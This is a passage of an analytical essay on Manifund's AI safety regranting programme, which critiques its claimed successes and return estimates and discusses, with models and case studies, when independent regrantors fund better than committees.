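The 2026 review is a list of successes that Manifund published in an appeal for donations. Manifund's staff asked Claude Cowork, an AI tool made by Anthropic, to look through the regrants and rank the best in hindsight. They thought the tool had done "a pretty good job" and published its top five picks and its eighth, without explaining why they left out the sixth and seventh. A ranking made this way presumably favours projects that became well known, even if they would have done so without the regrant.

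| Recipient | Regranted | When | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | August 2023 | Merged into Resolution in 2026 |
| Rob Long | $7,200 | October 2023 | Founded Eleos AI |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | July 2023 | Became a tool for interpretability researchers |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | July 2023 | Leads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | January 2024 | Became a standard test of hazardous knowledge |
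| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | September 2023 to August 2024 | Grew to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | August to December 2023 | Grew to about 40 people |

Manifund counts Neuronpedia and Bloom as one success because they ended up working together. The seven grants total about $741,000, or 15 percent of the $5.1 million on Manifund's dashboard. The other 85 percent went to 194 projects that aren't on the list.

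### Small grants that came early

Joel Becker's $7,200 grant paid for five weeks of Long's time. Long used it to finish a paper with Ethan Perez on whether an AI system's statements about itself could be evidence that it deserves moral consideration. Other researchers have since built on the paper. A year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. According to Manifund, Eleos's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was the first welfare evaluation that an AI company had officially commissioned.

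Long called the grant "absolutely clutch" in a belated update. He was already well established in the field and might well have founded Eleos anyway, but the grant clearly helped him finish the paper. Smaller donors brought his total to about $12,000, of which $2,020 remains in his Manifund account.

Chen's $2,500 went to Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had built Neuronpedia as a web game in which players guessed what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Chen paid for work that Lin had already done, because he admired the website and Lin's record of finishing apps. Chen wrote that he had only a weak sense of whether the game would help AI safety. A commenter didn't see the use of naming neurons and asked why the network couldn't do it itself.

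The game did not last. Another funder gave Lin $25,000 soon after Chen's grant, but by February 2024 he had spent all the money and was paying the bills himself. In Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he described dropping the game and rebuilding the site as a reference tool for researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund then supported the site, and in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) announced that anyone could use the code. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use the site.

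Chen considers this one of his most prescient grants. He was right about Lin, but Lin abandoned the product that the grant paid for. Chen paid at most a quarter of the $10,000 to $20,000 he thought the work would cost on the open market. The $25,000 probably did more than Chen's grant to keep Lin going.

Bloom also changed course. He had planned to study small AI models that move around simple grid worlds, hoping to find out how they represent goals. Four months in, he reported that the work had gone more slowly than he expected, that neither of his two posts had been particularly popular, and that he couldn't claim to have "moved the needle on alignment". His two main funders agreed when he asked to switch to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The software he wrote for this became SAE Lens, now a popular library,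 and he worked with DeepMind on a large public set of sparse autoencoders.

An evaluator would have called Bloom's grant a disappointment after four months but might now call it one of Manifund's best. By the time he succeeded, though, he also had a grant from another fund, Lightspeed, and supervision from Neel Nanda at MATS. His funders' willingness to let him drop the original plan mattered at least as much as their choice of that plan.

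ChinaTalk is harder to judge because it was already growing. When Jordan Schneider applied in 2023, he ran the newsletter and podcast part-time on $35,000 a year, without outside funding, and supported himself mainly by consulting. In *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, he requested $150,000, including $85,000 for a full-time researcher on China and AI safety. Becker had listened to the podcast for years, but found the proposal unfocused and worried about why no philanthropist had funded it. He offered $10,000 and later another $5,000, noting that he had become "more bearish" but still stood by most of his reasoning. Evan Hubinger gave most of the rest.

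ChinaTalk's newsletter grew 96 percent, from 26,000 subscribers before the first regrant to 51,000 when Richardson reviewed it about a year and a half later. Schneider's audience had grown 140 percent in the year before he applied, without any grant. Fast percentage growth gets harder as a newsletter gets bigger, so the slowdown doesn't mean that the money was wasted, but the subscriber numbers aren't evidence that it helped. Better evidence is that the $38,000 was more than a year's budget and let Schneider do less consulting. Richardson was also impressed that ChinaTalk covered the Chinese company DeepSeek well before its models alarmed investors in January 2025. ChinaTalk now lists Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic and Anthropic among its past funders.

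### Larger grants, and what Chen noticed about them

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users, was Manifund's largest grantee on the list and the one that least needed a regrantor to discover it. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, two months before the first regrant. Manifund says Apollo had earlier received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which would make the $335,000 in regrants about a seventh of its early money. Manifund's staff wrote in *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* that many regrantors had been independently excited about Apollo and that three had coordinated to fund it.

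Apollo has since built some of the first tests for scheming, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on models before their release, and grown from eight people to about 40. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Manifund guesses that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors and that Manifund's regrants therefore earned roughly a tenfold return, in a figurative sense, since they were donations. Manifund says this success is less exciting than some others because larger funders came first.

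Two Berkeley students, a PhD candidate and an undergraduate, started the WMDP benchmark. They wanted to pay experts to write questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that would measure dangerous knowledge without giving it away. Developers could then use the questions to check whether they had removed this knowledge from a model. Dan Hendrycks, a regrantor who runs the Center for AI Safety, recommended $280,000, but Manifund's *Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs* records that the staff cut this to $190,000 because that was all that remained in the regranting pot. The team still finished the benchmark, and Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* announced 4,157 questions and a new method for removing such knowledge from models. Hendrycks had declared that he would be advising the project, and his organisation released it, so the students might have found the money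 without Manifund.

The result for SaferAI is less clear. Adam Gleave, a regrantor who runs the research group FAR.AI, gave it $100,000 in February 2025. SaferAI had already published ratings of how well AI companies manage risk, which *TIME* magazine covered. SaferAI's proposal included plans to hire researchers and research assistants, involve senior advisers more, and start paying its director, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants. Richardson worried that inexperienced leaders were expanding the group too quickly and thought that money alone wouldn't solve this. Gleave still supported the grant because SaferAI was one of very few policy groups making progress in the European Union and couldn't accept money from Open Philanthropy. The second reason should count in the grant's favour by Richardson's own standard of finding opportunities that Open Philanthropy would miss. The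 review appeared within months of the payment, so Richardson could judge only SaferAI's prospects, and SaferAI isn't on Manifund's 2026 list.

All three poor fits were large grants from a single busy regrantor to a group that already had money. Chen compared them to late investments in companies that everyone already knows are good. A donor who wants regranting to uncover new projects learns little from such a grant, even if the money does good.

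Chen offered these traits as warning signs but also gave reasons to ignore them: a regrantor is sometimes right to spend a whole budget on one project, a proven organisation can sometimes use extra money better than a new one, and most regrants have only one regrantor anyway. Manifund's successes support his caveats. The WMDP grant was large and came from one busy regrantor, and Apollo's regrants were large and went to a group that already had millions. Hendrycks told Manifund in 2025 that WMDP would be a fairer example than AI Frontiers, because the grant was similar and had had more time to show results, and a year later WMDP was on the list of hits.

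### Did $143,000 grow 53-fold?

Manifund makes its strongest claim for Timaeus. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues wanted six months to test whether an approach they called developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. They thought a neural network acquires its internal structure in stages during training, and that researchers could understand that structure by watching it form. Hoogland applied through Manifund's open call, Rachel Weinberg offered to add 10 percent to what other regrantors gave, and Hubinger became the main funder.

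The team found sharp transitions in very simple models and gentler, hidden stages in larger ones. Its members published several papers and spoke at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) set out the approach before any of this funding. In a later review, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called it one of the most interesting in the field. Kosoy's opinion is useful because it concerns the research and comes from outside Manifund, though Timaeus has also listed Kosoy as an endorser when asking for money.

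Timaeus received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later in 2023, and $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The following month, Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported Coefficient's grant to Resolution.

Manifund (2026) asked how well Timaeus's first donors would have done if it had been a start-up. The calculation has four steps:

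1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
2. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but to be conservative, Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of the $160 million, or $32 million.
3. $32 million divided by $599,700 is about 53.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore have become $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget to date of $5.2 million.

Manifund says it assumes that all donations in a year form a single funding round and that Timaeus would have sold the same share of its impact equity every year. If the share is constant, the amount raised is proportional to the organisation's value. For example, a start-up that sells a fifth of itself for $1 million is worth $5 million. If it later sells another fifth for $10 million, it is worth $50 million, ten times as much as before.

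The first investors have earned less than tenfold, however, because a company issues new shares when it raises money. An investor who owns 10 percent before a round that sells a fifth of the company owns 8 percent afterwards. Timaeus had three later rounds by Manifund's way of counting, one each in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If each had sold 20 percent, the 2023 donors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 percent of their original stake, and their return would be about 27-fold instead of 53-fold.

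Resolution also may never receive the full $160 million. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the base lowers the return to 36-fold. The table also shows the return if Timaeus deserves 10 percent of the credit. That share is at least as defensible as 20 percent, because Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute.

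| Version | Return | Notional value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53-fold | $7.6M |
| Only the $108 million base | 36-fold | $5.2M |
| Three later rounds that each sell 20% | 27-fold | $3.9M |
| 10% of the credit for Timaeus | 27-fold | $3.8M |
| All three changes | 9-fold | $1.3M |

Any one of these changes would overturn Manifund's claim that the grant more than pays for the whole programme. With dilution alone, the claim holds only if each later round sold less than about 12 percent of the organisation. However, one of Manifund's other assumptions lowers its estimate. If the regrantors' $143,000 had been a separate round before the Survival and Flourishing Fund arrived, the organisation's value would have grown 224-fold. The method shouldn't carry much weight, because it can produce a multiple of 9 or 224 from the same facts.

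Rising budgets also inflate the result. Coefficient expected to commit about six times as much to technical AI safety and related work in 2026 as it had in 2024, and most of its grants over $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. A team of the same quality could therefore raise much more in 2026 than in 2023. Dividing 53 by six to adjust for this growth gives about nine.

Even a precise multiple would measure the wrong thing. A start-up investor who sells shares for a profit can spend the money on something else. Coefficient's $160 million pays for researchers and computing power, and none of it comes back to Manifund's donors. Resolution's research has yet to justify that cost, and Resolution was only about a month old when it announced the grant. If it had persuaded Coefficient to pay twice as much for the same research, Manifund's return would have doubled even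 though the world would have been worse off.

Later funding is still some evidence of how well a project turned out. Coefficient's staff know the field well, and their decision to back the Timaeus team in 2025 suggests that Hubinger had judged the team correctly two years earlier. But later funding measures funders' approval, which may accompany good research but isn't the same as the good a project has done.

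Timaeus might also have started without Manifund. Hoogland disclosed in his original proposal that the team had already sent similar, broader applications to Lightspeed and to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid within months. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its other funding regardless. Hoogland said that the regrants let the team start months earlier, and he was "pretty sure" that having public backers helped significantly with later fundraising. Manifund also thinks that early comments from Hubinger and Ryan Kidd probably helped with the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

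If there was an 80 percent chance that Timaeus would have started anyway, the regrantors could claim a fifth of the outcome, plus the value of a few months' head start. A fifth of Manifund's $7.6 million is $1.5 million, still more than ten times what the regrantors gave. Timaeus looks like a very good grant on almost any assumptions, but Manifund can't use it to show that the other $5 million was well spent.

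### The projects missing from the lists

Manifund argues that in hits-based giving, a handful of successes is enough to "prove the value of our program". One grant that did more good than the whole programme cost would give donors their money's worth even if every other project failed, provided none of the others did serious harm. But showing that a grant did this much good requires knowing how much good the project did and how much of it would have happened anyway, and Manifund has no numbers for either.

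A list of successful projects is also weak evidence that regrantors choose well. Suppose regrantors had no skill, and any AI safety project that sought funding in these years had a 3 percent chance of becoming prominent. Their 201 projects would then include about six prominent ones by luck, the same number as on Manifund's list. The 3 percent figure is hypothetical, but nobody can rule it out without knowing how similar projects that regrantors rejected turned out. The true figure may have been higher, because the field was receiving a lot of money and new organisations had a good chance of surviving.

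Manifund announced its grants to Apollo and Timaeus alongside $60,000 for a write-up on agency and disempowerment and $40,000 for Aaron Silverbook's attempt to end tooth decay. Neither of the latter two projects appears in either review. They may have failed, or gone reasonably well without becoming famous.

One of the public disappointments involves Timaeus. In 2024 Hoogland asked for $670,000 for eight months of work on practical safety problems, but received $80,680, about an eighth of that, from Chen, Gleave and other donors. Gleave was impressed by the team but warned that he didn't understand the underlying theory well enough to judge it, and that he had previously seen elegant theories of neural networks explain very little. He also disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and that Hoogland worked from the offices of Gleave's organisation.

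The final report, in Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, came in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped:

| Planned project | What happened |
|---|---|
| A test based on understanding how a model works | The team never published the main study, but put some of its ideas into a paper that the UK AI Security Institute funded |
| A detector for hidden behaviours planted in a model | The team didn't build one. Someone else completed a similar project successfully |
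| A study of why training can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it | It led to a position paper and to research that continues |
| A study of attacks that use very long prompts | The team didn't do it |

Hoogland blamed the funding shortfall and changes in priorities. This is a reasonable record for research with an eighth of its budget, and other funders kept the team going. Still, the same organisation produced both Manifund's greatest success and one of its more modest results, and a donor who read only the 2026 appeal would know about just one of them.

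One regrantor, Gleave, also knowingly funded a failed project. He gave money retroactively to Alex Lintz, who had taken a career risk to start an organisation that "didn't pan out". Gleave wanted Lintz to be able to try again, though he wrote that he wouldn't usually fund such work after the fact. If supporters of regranting want people to attempt projects that will probably fail, somebody has to make sure those people can afford to fail. A review that counts only successful projects would give this grant no credit for doing so.

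Grantees' reports like Hoogland's and Bloom's are more candid than most fundraising material, but they are a poor substitute for an evaluation. Grantees choose what to include and often post late. Hoogland and Bloom had both moved on to better work, or were about to, when they described their setbacks. Someone who left the field after their project failed has little reason to write about what happened.

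This problem extends beyond regranting. Kidd helped pay for a study of AI safety organisations' impact because he knew of very little public analysis of that kind. He funded only part of it to leave room for other donors and to reduce his conflict of interest, since he helps run MATS and advises several other projects.

### How to find out

The simplest improvement would be to score every regrant rather than a handful. An outside organisation could remove the regrantors' names and any mention of later funding, then give assessors each project's original proposal and whatever it produced. The assessors would judge whether the team did what it had planned or something better, whether anyone used the results, and how likely the work would have been without the grant. Two people should score each project separately, so that readers can see how often they disagree. Projects should also be scored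 the same length of time after their grants, perhaps three years, because Bloom's grant looked so different after four months.

Scoring all 201 projects would cost about $200,000, or only 4 percent of what regrantors have given. This assumes two assessors each spend five hours on every project, about 2,000 hours in total, at $100 an hour. A random sample of 50 would cost $50,000 but would have only a one-in-four chance of including any given project, such as Timaeus. Because a few projects may account for most of the value, a small sample would probably miss the grants that matter most. The assessors could score all the largest grants and sample the rest, but this could still miss a small grant that turned out very well, such as Neuronpedia's.

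Removing names would only partly work, because AI safety is a small field and anyone qualified to assess developmental interpretability would recognise Timaeus. Assessors from neighbouring fields would be less likely to know how the project turned out, but might be worse at judging the research.

Blind scores would show how good the funded projects were, but not what difference the money made. To measure that, evaluators would need to compare them with similar projects that weren't funded. Many proposals from Manifund's 2023 open call never received funding, and the site records how close each came to its minimum. Evaluators could compare projects that just reached the minimum with those that just missed it. But regrantors can see how much each project has raised, and can add $1,000 to one they like that is $1,000 short, so the projects just above the minimum may be better than those just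 below. Some unsuccessful applicants will also have found money elsewhere, and evaluators would have to ask which ones did.

Manifund rejected two grants at the end of 2023 only because the money had run out, so those applicants offer a cleaner comparison with the funded projects. Finding out what happened to those applicants would be useful, but two cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

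Manifund could learn more from a lottery, which Parker Whitfill suggested for the Future Fund. Regrantors would still fund the projects they felt sure about and reject the ones they disliked. They would pool the borderline proposals, and Manifund would fund half of those at random. Any later difference between the halves, beyond what chance would produce, would be the effect of the funding. Regrantors would give up little, since they have no strong view about borderline proposals.

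The main difficulty is sample size. If 10 percent of unfunded projects and 20 percent of funded ones succeeded, the lottery would need about 200 projects in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Those 400 borderline proposals would outnumber all the regrants Manifund has ever made. Measuring a more common outcome would take fewer. For example, if half of the applicants without a grant and 70 percent of those with one were still working on AI safety two years later, about 90 people in each group would be enough. Several funders together could reach that number in a year or two. They would learn whether small grants keep people in the field, but not whether those people go on to do anything important.

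A lottery among borderline proposals also can't test the grants that regrantors were sure about, which is where they claim to have special knowledge. Manifund could check this more easily by asking regrantors to write down forecasts when they make a grant, such as the chance that the team will publish a usable result within two years, or that another funder will support it anyway. Becker and several others made their names as forecasters, and Manifund grew out of a company that scores predictions. After a few years, donors could see which regrantors predicted their grants' results well, including those whose best projects never became famous.

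## When do independent regrantors choose better than a committee?

Manifund's results can't yet show whether its regrantors choose better than a committee would. But economists and philosophers have studied the general problem, and some science agencies have let individuals make funding decisions. Their work suggests that independent regrantors do best when they know something a committee doesn't and when a bad grant wastes money without doing further harm. If one bad project could do great damage, requiring several people to agree is safer.

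### What one person can know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether a central authority or many separate people would make better use of what a society knows. He thought the answer depended on the kind of knowledge. A body of well-chosen experts may have the best command of science, but a lot of useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as a machine standing idle, a ship sailing half empty or "somebody's skill which could be better utilized". This knowledge is hard to pass on to a central office as statistics, because statistics lump together cases that differ in important ways. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot".

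The regrantor in the earlier example, who meets a physics graduate at a workshop, needs both kinds of knowledge. He knows that the graduate's income stops in June, which no foundation could have looked up. But a panel of specialists might judge better than he can whether the graduate's idea for catching cheating models would work, because that is a scientific question. Hayek's argument is most convincing for small grants that depend on knowing a person's situation, and less convincing for a large project whose plan any expert can read.

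Hayek's argument may also apply to only a small part of a regrantor's budget. Joel Becker thought his returns fell sharply after the first $10,000 or so, and that his later grants relied more on taste than on private information. That argument gives no reason to think one person's taste is better than a panel's.

Hayek also thought that people on the spot need to know how their decisions fit into the wider economy, and that they learn this from prices. A manufacturer doesn't need to know why tin has become scarce, because the higher price is enough to make them use less of it. Philanthropy has no similar prices. Manifold Markets' *How to spend 100x more on safety*, a set of working notes, describes grant funding as "a command economy". Regranting decentralises the decisions but doesn't supply prices. A regrantor who wonders whether $20,000 would do more good elsewhere has to read other people's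 write-ups or ask around.

### How many people should have to agree

Even well-informed people make mistakes, and an organisation's rules affect which mistakes get through. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies with "polyarchies", in which a project goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it, as in regranting. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees that require a set number of approvals.

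Suppose each of n reviewers independently approves a certain kind of project with probability p. If one approval is enough, the project's chance of funding is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If it needs at least k approvals, the chance is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

In a simple example, five reviewers each independently approve a good project with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.05. If any one of them can fund a project, 83 percent of good projects and 23 percent of bad ones get funded. If three must agree, only 16 percent of good projects and 0.1 percent of bad ones do. The table applies these rates to 20 good projects, each worth 10 units, and 80 bad ones, each worth either −1 or −10 units.

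| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Net value if a bad one costs 1 | Net value if a bad one costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | 20 | 80 | 120 | −600 |
| One approval | 16.6 | 18.1 | 148 | −15 |
| Two approvals | 9.4 | 1.8 | 93 | 76 |
| Three approvals | 3.3 | 0.1 | 33 | 32 |

Letting regrantors choose independently works much better than requiring majority approval when bad projects do little harm, because a committee that requires three approvals rejects five out of six good projects. But when a bad project does as much harm as a good one does good, independent choice is worse than funding nothing. The two rules do equally well when a bad project does about 7.4 units of harm.

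Requiring two approvals does better than a majority vote in both cases. It is also the best of these rules when a bad project does between about 4.4 and 36 units of harm. An operator that worries about harmful grants could therefore get most of a committee's protection by asking for a second opinion. A majority vote is worthwhile only if a bad project does more than three and a half times as much harm as a good one does good.

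When each bad project loses 1 unit, funding all 100 projects without reading them would produce 120 units, so the five independent reviewers add only 28. Sah and Stiglitz showed that the best number of required approvals rises as the pool of projects gets worse. If the pool is good enough, reviewing projects adds no value.

These results assume that the funder can afford every project its reviewers approve. In the example, independent choice produces about 35 grants, while majority approval produces three. If the funder could afford only three grants and picked them at random from the approved projects, independent choice would yield about 13 units and majority approval 29. A lenient rule therefore suits a funder with more money than good proposals. Manifund's regrantors spent nearly all of their 2025 budgets, so they had reason to be choosier than the basic example suggests.

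The rules also take different amounts of reviewers' time. A committee of five that reads 100 proposals carries out 500 reviews. Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy needs about 417, because reviewers stop once somebody has approved a project. With 500 reviews, the funder could instead have 500 different projects read once each. If the extra projects were as good as the original 100, it would fund 30 good ones and 20 bad ones. The net value would be 280 units if each bad project subtracts 1 unit, or 100 units if each subtracts 10. In both cases, that is more than any rule in the table achieves, though the funder would have to pay for 50 grants.

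This is probably closer to how regranting works. In Manifund's 2025 cycle, 63 of the 88 projects each had the backing of only one regrantor, and there is no sign that every regrantor looks at every proposal. The main benefit may be that regrantors together look at more projects, not that each project gets several chances.

A committee can also waste one member's local knowledge. Suppose a reviewer who knows the applicant has an 80 percent chance of recognising a good project, while four strangers each have a 30 percent chance. The project has an 80 percent chance of being funded if that reviewer decides alone, but about 30 percent if three of the five must approve it.

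Sah and Stiglitz assumed that reviewers report only a yes or a no. Members of a real committee can explain their reasons, and the one who knows the applicant might persuade the others. The figures therefore somewhat understate how well committees choose when they have time for a proper discussion.

Regrantors often ask how much to worry when another funder has turned a project down, and the example also helps answer this. At the start, 20 percent of projects are good. Among the projects rejected by a committee that needs three approvals, about 17 percent are good, so rejection by a very strict funder is only weak evidence of low quality. The figure falls to 12 percent if the committee needs two approvals, so a regrantor should worry more about rejection by a more generous funder.

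### When the most optimistic person decides

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the group will act too often, even if all its members are unselfish and none is biased towards action. Some will overestimate the benefits and others will underestimate them, but the person with the highest estimate decides whether the group acts.

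The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to pay too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

In the basic model, each person estimates a project's value with a random error. Suppose a project is harmful, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of mistaking it for a good project. If four people can each act alone, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 percent. The chance rises to 89 percent with 13 people, the number of Manifund regrantors who gave money in 2025, and to more than 99 percent with 34, the number on Manifund's list for 2026.

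These figures overstate the danger for regranting because they hold only if every regrantor considers the project and can afford it. Most bad grants also do limited damage. If a regrantor pays $10,000 for a study that nobody uses, the donor loses $10,000 and a researcher loses some time. The curse matters much more for projects that could spread dangerous knowledge or speed up AI development, because the harm would fall on people outside the programme and refusing a second grant would not undo it.

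Bostrom and colleagues suggested several ways to counter the curse:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.
- Each person can set a higher bar, knowing that the others may have looked at the project and decided against it.
- The group can vote, follow existing rules or let one member decide.

In one model, projects are worth zero on average, and both their true values and people's errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of one. Someone deciding alone should fund any project they estimate to be worth more than zero. If two people can each fund a project independently, both should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. A regrantor can apply these thresholds without talking to anyone, but has to guess how many others have considered the project.

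Manifund's public comments help regrantors share their reasoning. Its staff can veto a grant, but their legal review doesn't cover whether the project is a good idea.

Vetoes can also stop good projects. Bostrom and colleagues noted that when any one member can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides whether it goes ahead. If each of five committee members has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, giving each of them a veto will block about 41 percent of good projects.

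Bostrom and colleagues also considered the objection that a lot of progress has come from people who ignored their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also allowed that acting alone could have done more good than harm in societies that were too deferential. A forum reply takes a more favourable view of acting alone in its title, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*.

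Some extra boldness may help in AI safety funding. Coefficient gives so much more than Manifund's regrantors that if its staff are too cautious about unusual projects, a few regrantors can't push funding too far in the other direction. But this only justifies funding projects that large funders reject as odd or unproven. If large funders reject a project as dangerous, regrantors should take that concern seriously.

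### When regrantors influence one another

The calculations so far treat reviewers' mistakes as independent. But regrantors read each other's comments, know many of the same people and often work in the same few organisations. Suppose that half of all projects make the same impression on all five reviewers, who then all approve or all reject them, and that the reviewers judge the other half independently as before. The table gives the net value first when a bad project subtracts 1 unit, then when it subtracts 10.

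| How reviewers judge | One approval | Three approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 148 / −15 | 33 / 32 |
| With the same impression of half the projects | 102 / 3 | 44 / 26 |
| With the same impression of every project | 56 / 20 | 56 / 20 |

The two rules become more alike when reviewers share opinions. If all five reviewers always agree, the donor funds the same projects under either rule as one reviewer would choose alone. Independent choice then finds fewer good projects because no reviewer notices what the others miss, and majority approval offers less protection from bad projects because all five reviewers make the same mistakes.

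Manifund's regrantors are somewhere between these extremes, since Marcus Abramovitch and others have sometimes relied on each other's endorsements but have also looked into projects themselves.

Making the comments private would restore some independence, but it would also remove the discussion that helps people notice when a colleague is overenthusiastic. As a compromise, regrantors could record a score before they can see anyone else's comments. They could still change their minds afterwards, and Manifund could see how often they had agreed independently.

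### Funder chicken

Independent funders can also be too slow, because each may wait for another to fund a project they all like. Manifund says this problem, known as funder chicken, makes fundraising "a slog" for charities, whereas venture capitalists race each other to invest.

Suppose a project would do 10 units of good, and the money it needs would do 4 units in a funder's next-best grant. Each funder would rather pay than see the project fail, but would most like somebody else to pay. If two funders each pay with probability 0.6, neither can do better by switching to always paying or always waiting, because paying yields 10 − 4 = 6 units and waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The chance that neither pays is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent. With five funders, the same balance holds when each pays about 20 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody pays rises to 32 percent.

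This happens only if funders value their own grants more than each other's. If they cared equally about all the good the group did, they wouldn't mind whose budget shrank. This can happen even when regrantors are unselfish, because each may believe that they would spend the remaining money better than the others would.

Funder chicken, in which each funder waits for another to pay, mostly affects projects that are obviously good. A regrantor who is the only one to like a strange project can't expect another funder to step in, so they have no reason to wait. A programme of independent regrantors could therefore fund doubtful projects faster than the ones everybody likes.

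In Richardson's review, Austin Chen remembered "a bit of 'regrantor game of chicken'" over two such projects, Timaeus and Apollo Research. Chen didn't say how long the standoff lasted, but it can't have done much harm, because both groups received money within the programme's first few months. Several regrantors eventually shared the cost of each project, which is a sensible solution because each funder then gives less.

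Chen's remedy is for funders to think like angel investors, who want to get into a good company early. Manifund would also reward early funders through an impact market. In such a market, the regrantors who backed Timaeus in 2023 could have sold their notional shares when it merged into Resolution, then spent the proceeds on new projects. Until one exists, Manifund suggests that donors look at who made the best early grants when deciding whom to trust with money.

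Rewarding regrantors for being early would make waiting less attractive but could also encourage them to rush. Manifund praises investors who say yes after one call for fear that someone else will invest first. Following that example is risky for a group prone to the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic person is also likely to be the fastest. The reward would also go to a regrantor who merely funded a project a week before Coefficient would have.

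Funders could also coordinate. In a conversation that Chen published, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong called philanthropy "one of the most cursed games" and discussed plans for a better shared platform. If funders can see what others intend to fund, they have less reason to guess.

### Evidence from ARPA-E

ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research, is a useful test case because its programme directors can overrule expert reviewers. Outside experts score each proposal, but a director on a three-year term recommends which ones to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

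Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, collected the scores of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and interviewed nine current and former staff members. Most proposals had two to four reviewers, and directors chose 31 percent of all proposals. Goldstein and Kearney then worked out which projects would have won if the agency had funded those with the highest average scores. For example, the directors of a battery programme funded 9 of 74 proposals, so any winner that ranked below ninth by average score was funded because of a director's judgment.

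Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent would not have been funded if proposals had been chosen by average reviewer score. Reviewers' scores still influenced the directors, and each extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points. But among proposals with the same average, directors preferred those that reviewers disagreed about. A high score from the most enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal considerably, while a low score from the least enthusiastic one hardly hurt it.

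The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on publications, patents and signs of commercial interest. This suggests that directors could overrule reviewers without an obvious loss of quality, but it's limited support for individual discretion. Directors had chosen both groups, so the comparison doesn't show how the high-scoring proposals they rejected would have done. With only about 90 projects in one group and 75 in the other, a difference of nearly 15 percentage points in the share that published a paper could be due to chance. The study also measured results after only a few years, even though ARPA-E was looking for transformational technology.

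ARPA-E's directors also had advantages that most regrantors lack. They worked full time, designed the programmes themselves, and read several reviews and the applicants' replies before deciding. Some told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the reviewers' scores but read their comments. The study is therefore evidence for giving one well-advised person the final say, but not for letting that person decide without advice.

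A regranting programme could adopt part of this system cheaply by paying two outside experts $200 each to review every proposed grant above $50,000, while leaving the decision to the regrantor. Only six grants in Manifund's 2025 cycle were that large, so the reviews would have cost $2,400.

### Evidence from medical research

Regrantors often fund people they know or people whose work resembles their own. Danielle Li studied a similar problem at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Its reviewers are working scientists who know their own areas best and may want those areas to get more money.

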